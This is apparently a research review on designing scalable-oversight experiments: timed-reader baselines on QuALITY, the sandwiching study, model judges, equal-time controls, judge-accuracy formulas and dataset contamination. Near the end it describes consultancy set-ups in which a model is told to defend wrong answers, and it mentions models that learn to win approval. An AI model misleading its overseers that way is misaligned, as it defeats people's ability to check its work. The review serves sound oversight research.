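An experiment on splitting a story among many people would need a comparison group of timed readers working alone. Researchers have used such readers for three purposes, and a score that suits one purpose can be misleading when used for another.

### A floor, a check and a filter

| Purpose | Who used timed readers this way | What it requires |
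|---|---|---|
| A floor that assistance has to beat | Parrish and colleagues (single-turn study), Bowman and colleagues | The same kind of people, questions and total time as in the assisted group, and real effort |
| A check that the task is too hard for unaided people | Bowman and colleagues | A low timed score from people who tried, and a high untimed score on the same questions |
| A filter for choosing questions | Pang and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues | Several votes per question from readers of similar skill, and new readers for any later baseline |

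Bowman and colleagues wanted the unaided group in the sandwiching experiment to show that careful people do poorly alone, which leaves room for a model to help, and to provide a baseline for measuring how much the model added. These aims conflict over the participant who scored 89% unaided. Leaving that person out is reasonable when choosing people who need help, but it makes the baseline too low, because the baseline should show what people recruited this way can do by themselves.

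The same conflict arises over effort, because low scores from people who don't try make the task look suitably hard and any assistant look useful. QuALITY's timed readers earned money for right answers and had to pass catch questions. In the sandwiching experiment, the evidence of effort is the researchers' own impression and the several pages of comments each participant sent them.

### Is a lack of time a fair substitute for a lack of ability?

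One argument for time limits is cost. QuALITY's timed readers earned about 33 cents per answer. In one of the studies in *Confirmation bias*, people earned $17.50 for each question they researched about law, surgery or Lojban (an invented language), which they lacked the knowledge to answer. An experiment needs about 1,560 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%. That would cost about $500 per group at QuALITY's rate and $27,000 at the other study's rate.

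A time limit also makes it easier to establish the right answers. Fresh readers with no time limit matched QuALITY's gold labels 93.5% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also used specialised exam questions, but the 90% expert score for those was only a guess at how a committee of experts would do. The assisted group's vote was right on 78% of the exam questions, and nobody knows how much room for improvement was left.

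The main argument against time limits is that a hurried person can still check any single claim. A timed reader who doubts that a character named Dennis went into rehab can search the story for the passage, whereas someone who knows no Lojban can look up a word but may not notice that a sentence's grammar is wrong. A method could therefore succeed with timed judges because they can make a few spot checks, but fail with a supervisor who cannot make any.

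Time pressure may also change how people work. In the sandwiching experiment, timed participants rarely restarted a conversation to test the assistant's consistency, and Ought found that a 90-second limit made people frantic. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that mental load worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. So a method that fails under a time limit might still succeed for a supervisor who has a week but can't follow all the work.

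However, there was no sign in the sandwiching experiment that time pressure made people too trusting. With the assistant, the timed QuALITY participants were about as confident as they were accurate. The exam-question participants, who had no time limit but lacked subject knowledge, were 80% confident and right 75.4% of the time. Their calibration error was 12 points, compared with 7 for the QuALITY group. Being able to check an answer may matter more than having time to think, although each group had only four people.

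On balance, a time limit is a reasonable way to test whether a method helps people find and weigh evidence they could understand, but a poor way to test supervision of work they could not understand however much time they had.

### Hiding the text, or using a model as the judge

Withholding the story removes some of these problems, because reading speed, time pressure and search skill no longer matter. But the unaided baseline becomes little more than a guess. In the study by Khan and colleagues, people who saw only the question and two answers scored 60%, or 0.20 after correction for chance. Almost any relevant quotation should improve on that score.

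A weaker language model can also stand in for the human judge. It can make thousands of judgments cheaply without getting tired, and its handicap is limited ability, which is closer to the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve than a time limit is. But a stronger judge may do better simply because it knows more. *Confirmation bias* raises this objection to a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, in which more capable judges did better at assessing debates. The questions stayed equally difficult, so the better judges may have worked out the answers themselves.

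Results from model judges also don't always carry over to people. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's mistaken beliefs but not those of weaker models. But when the model being overseen was wrong, both people and weaker models judged more accurately if they saw arguments for both answers. Model judges are useful for trying out many methods, but claims about human supervisors need to be tested on people.

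### What a fair comparison needs

The table applies seven conditions to the QuALITY half of the sandwiching experiment.

| Condition | The risk without it | Did the experiment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same people in both conditions, or random assignment | One group is simply better | Yes, but everyone used the assistant first |
| Equal total time, including time spent with the assistant | The assisted group gets longer to work | Yes, five minutes for everything |
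| Practice until scores level off | Learning looks like a benefit of help, or hides one | Unclear, with no trend reported for unaided work |
| A score for the model alone | People get credit for copying the model | Yes, with and without written-out reasoning |
| Separate individual and pooled scores | The benefit of voting looks like a benefit of help | Yes |
| Correction for chance | Scores with different numbers of options look comparable | Not needed, since every question had four options |
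| No removal of strong readers after seeing results | The floor is too low | No |

Chen and colleagues divided their 16 readers into four groups to control for order. Half the readers started with the ordinary PDF and half with the reading program, and each of the two court judgments appeared equally often in each format. If readers tire, or if one judgment is easier, that affects both formats about equally.

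In the sandwiching experiment, the questions answered with and without help were different random samples, so one sample may have been easier. The resulting margin of error on the difference would be largest if all four people always got the same questions right and wrong. Even then, it would be about 13 points either way, well below the 28-point gain.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gave assisted and unassisted reviewers equal time. A default judgment is a ruling a court can make when a defendant doesn't respond. Participants reviewed 12 cases each, with the same files and the same 10-minute countdown per case, but only some saw an AI assistant's recommendations and citations. The two groups sat in separate rooms and didn't know about each other's conditions.

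Even with equal time limits, researchers must decide how to score unfinished work. In the default-judgment study, the website recorded "satisfied" for any requirement a participant hadn't finished, so a slow reviewer could appear to have approved something they had never looked at. If unaided people ran out of time more often than aided people, this rule would change their error rate for reasons unrelated to their judgment. Researchers could avoid the problem by reporting unfinished answers separately.

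QuALITY's timed readers gained 19 points between the first and last rounds, so practice matters. An experimenter could have everyone practise on separate questions until their scores level off, then use those scores to decide who is slow enough to take part. Fixing this rule in advance would avoid having to drop anyone after the main test.

Comparisons with pooled scores should also account for the total time people spent. The four assisted people who voted had up to 20 minutes between them. In that time, one person working alone could read an average story and would probably score higher than the group.

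### Beating a model that is usually right

If a model is right more often than an unaided person, that person can do better by accepting all its answers. A useful oversight method should therefore beat both the timed reader and the model alone. Suppose that a model is right on a share m of two-option questions, and that a judge rejects a share r of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones. Then

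judge's accuracy = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)c

This is higher than m only if

c/r > m/(1 − m)

The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a judge to improve on accepting every answer. To do so, the judge has to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the model is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* reports two tests comparing people with a model that was right 75% of the time. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time. After a conversation with GPT-3.5, they were right 71% of the time, which was 16 points better than their first guesses but significantly worse than if they had copied the model's original answers.

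In the second test, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% when the model also gave them a list of research suggestions. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

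Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main test. The group was small and not randomly assigned, and its average has a margin of error of about nine points. Even so, GPT-4's answer seems to have added little once the unaided people had the same time and web access. An experimenter who compares assisted work with a first guess, as the first test did, could easily credit the assistant with what people would have found by themselves.

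Neither test used long texts or a strict limit on reading time. The questions had only two options, the help was simple, and the models date from 2023, so the results don't show how well timed judges can check answers about a story.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses the conversations from the sandwiching experiment. On exam questions, people who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to be right. They may have answered what they already knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest, a strategy that would help less as models answer more questions correctly. But harder questions may take more messages, so this is weak evidence of deference.

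The reanalysis found no such pattern for QuALITY. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages whether their final answer was right or wrong. They were very unlikely to know anything about the stories beforehand, so we can't explain their higher score by saying that they deferred to the model except where they already knew the answer.

### Is there still a gap on QuALITY?

To repeat that experiment, researchers would need a model that does better than timed readers but worse than untimed ones. The table shows selected scores from Pang and colleagues' leaderboard, last updated in September 2024.

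| Who or what answered | Year | All test questions | HARD subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the original models | 2021 | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4 with RAPTOR | 2023 | 82.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o with a system based on RAPTOR | 2024 | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| Majority of three untimed readers | 2021 | 93.5% | 89.1% |

The two best entries used RAPTOR to select material from each story, so their scores probably understate what a model can do with the full text. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full stories, it got 92% to 95% of the two-option questions right, a corrected score of 0.84 to 0.90. A single untimed reader scored 0.88 on four-option questions.

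No one appears to have published QuALITY scores for the strongest models of 2026, either overall or on HARD questions. Since a 2024 model already scored close to untimed readers, little or no gap probably remains. Any remaining gap would be hard to interpret, because a judge who appears to catch a strong model's mistake may only be agreeing with a faulty gold label.

Some of a newer model's score may also come from memory. Most of the texts are on Project Gutenberg, and anyone can download the dataset, so a model trained on much of the web may well have seen the stories and perhaps the answers. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew particular books and found that they tended to have memorised the ones that were popular on the web. Forgotten magazine stories should be less affected than famous novels. But outsiders can't confirm what OpenAI's models were trained on,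 and according to *Speak, Memory*, mere familiarity with a book is enough to contaminate a test.

There is some evidence that smaller models know little about these stories. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) chose QuALITY for *Synthetic continued pretraining* because they wanted texts that ordinary training data covered poorly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in their experiment Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, got 39.5% of the questions right without seeing the stories. That score doesn't suggest that the model remembered the stories, since another model trained to use clues in the questions and options got 43.3% of the test questions right.

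The researchers then trained Llama on 455 million tokens of text that GPT-4 had written about the stories. Llama's accuracy without access to the stories rose to 56.2%. Yang and colleagues calculate that this gain was 80% of what access to the stories would have given. A larger model trained on enough material about a story could likewise answer from memory, and its score would then be a poor measure of how well it reads.

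An experimenter can check for this by asking the model the questions without the stories. They can also compare its accuracy on the public development questions with its accuracy on the test questions, which the leaderboard scores from submitted answers. This comparison could show whether the model has memorised the answer key. Newly written stories would be safer, but they would need their own untimed validation.

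Using a weaker model would restore the gap. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), which tests ways of compressing what a model stores about a text, reports 71.1% accuracy on QuALITY without compression in an experiment with small models such as Qwen3-4B. That is well above the timed readers' score and well below the untimed readers'. But people who learn to catch a small model's mistakes may not catch the rarer, less obvious mistakes of a strong one.

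Alternatively, researchers can keep a strong model and tell it to defend a wrong answer half the time, as in consultancy. A judge who accepts everything it says will then be right only 50% of the time on two-option questions, however capable the model is. Timed readers remain a useful floor, and untimed readers can still supply the answer key. However, a model told to mislead may behave differently from one that is honestly mistaken or has learned to win approval.
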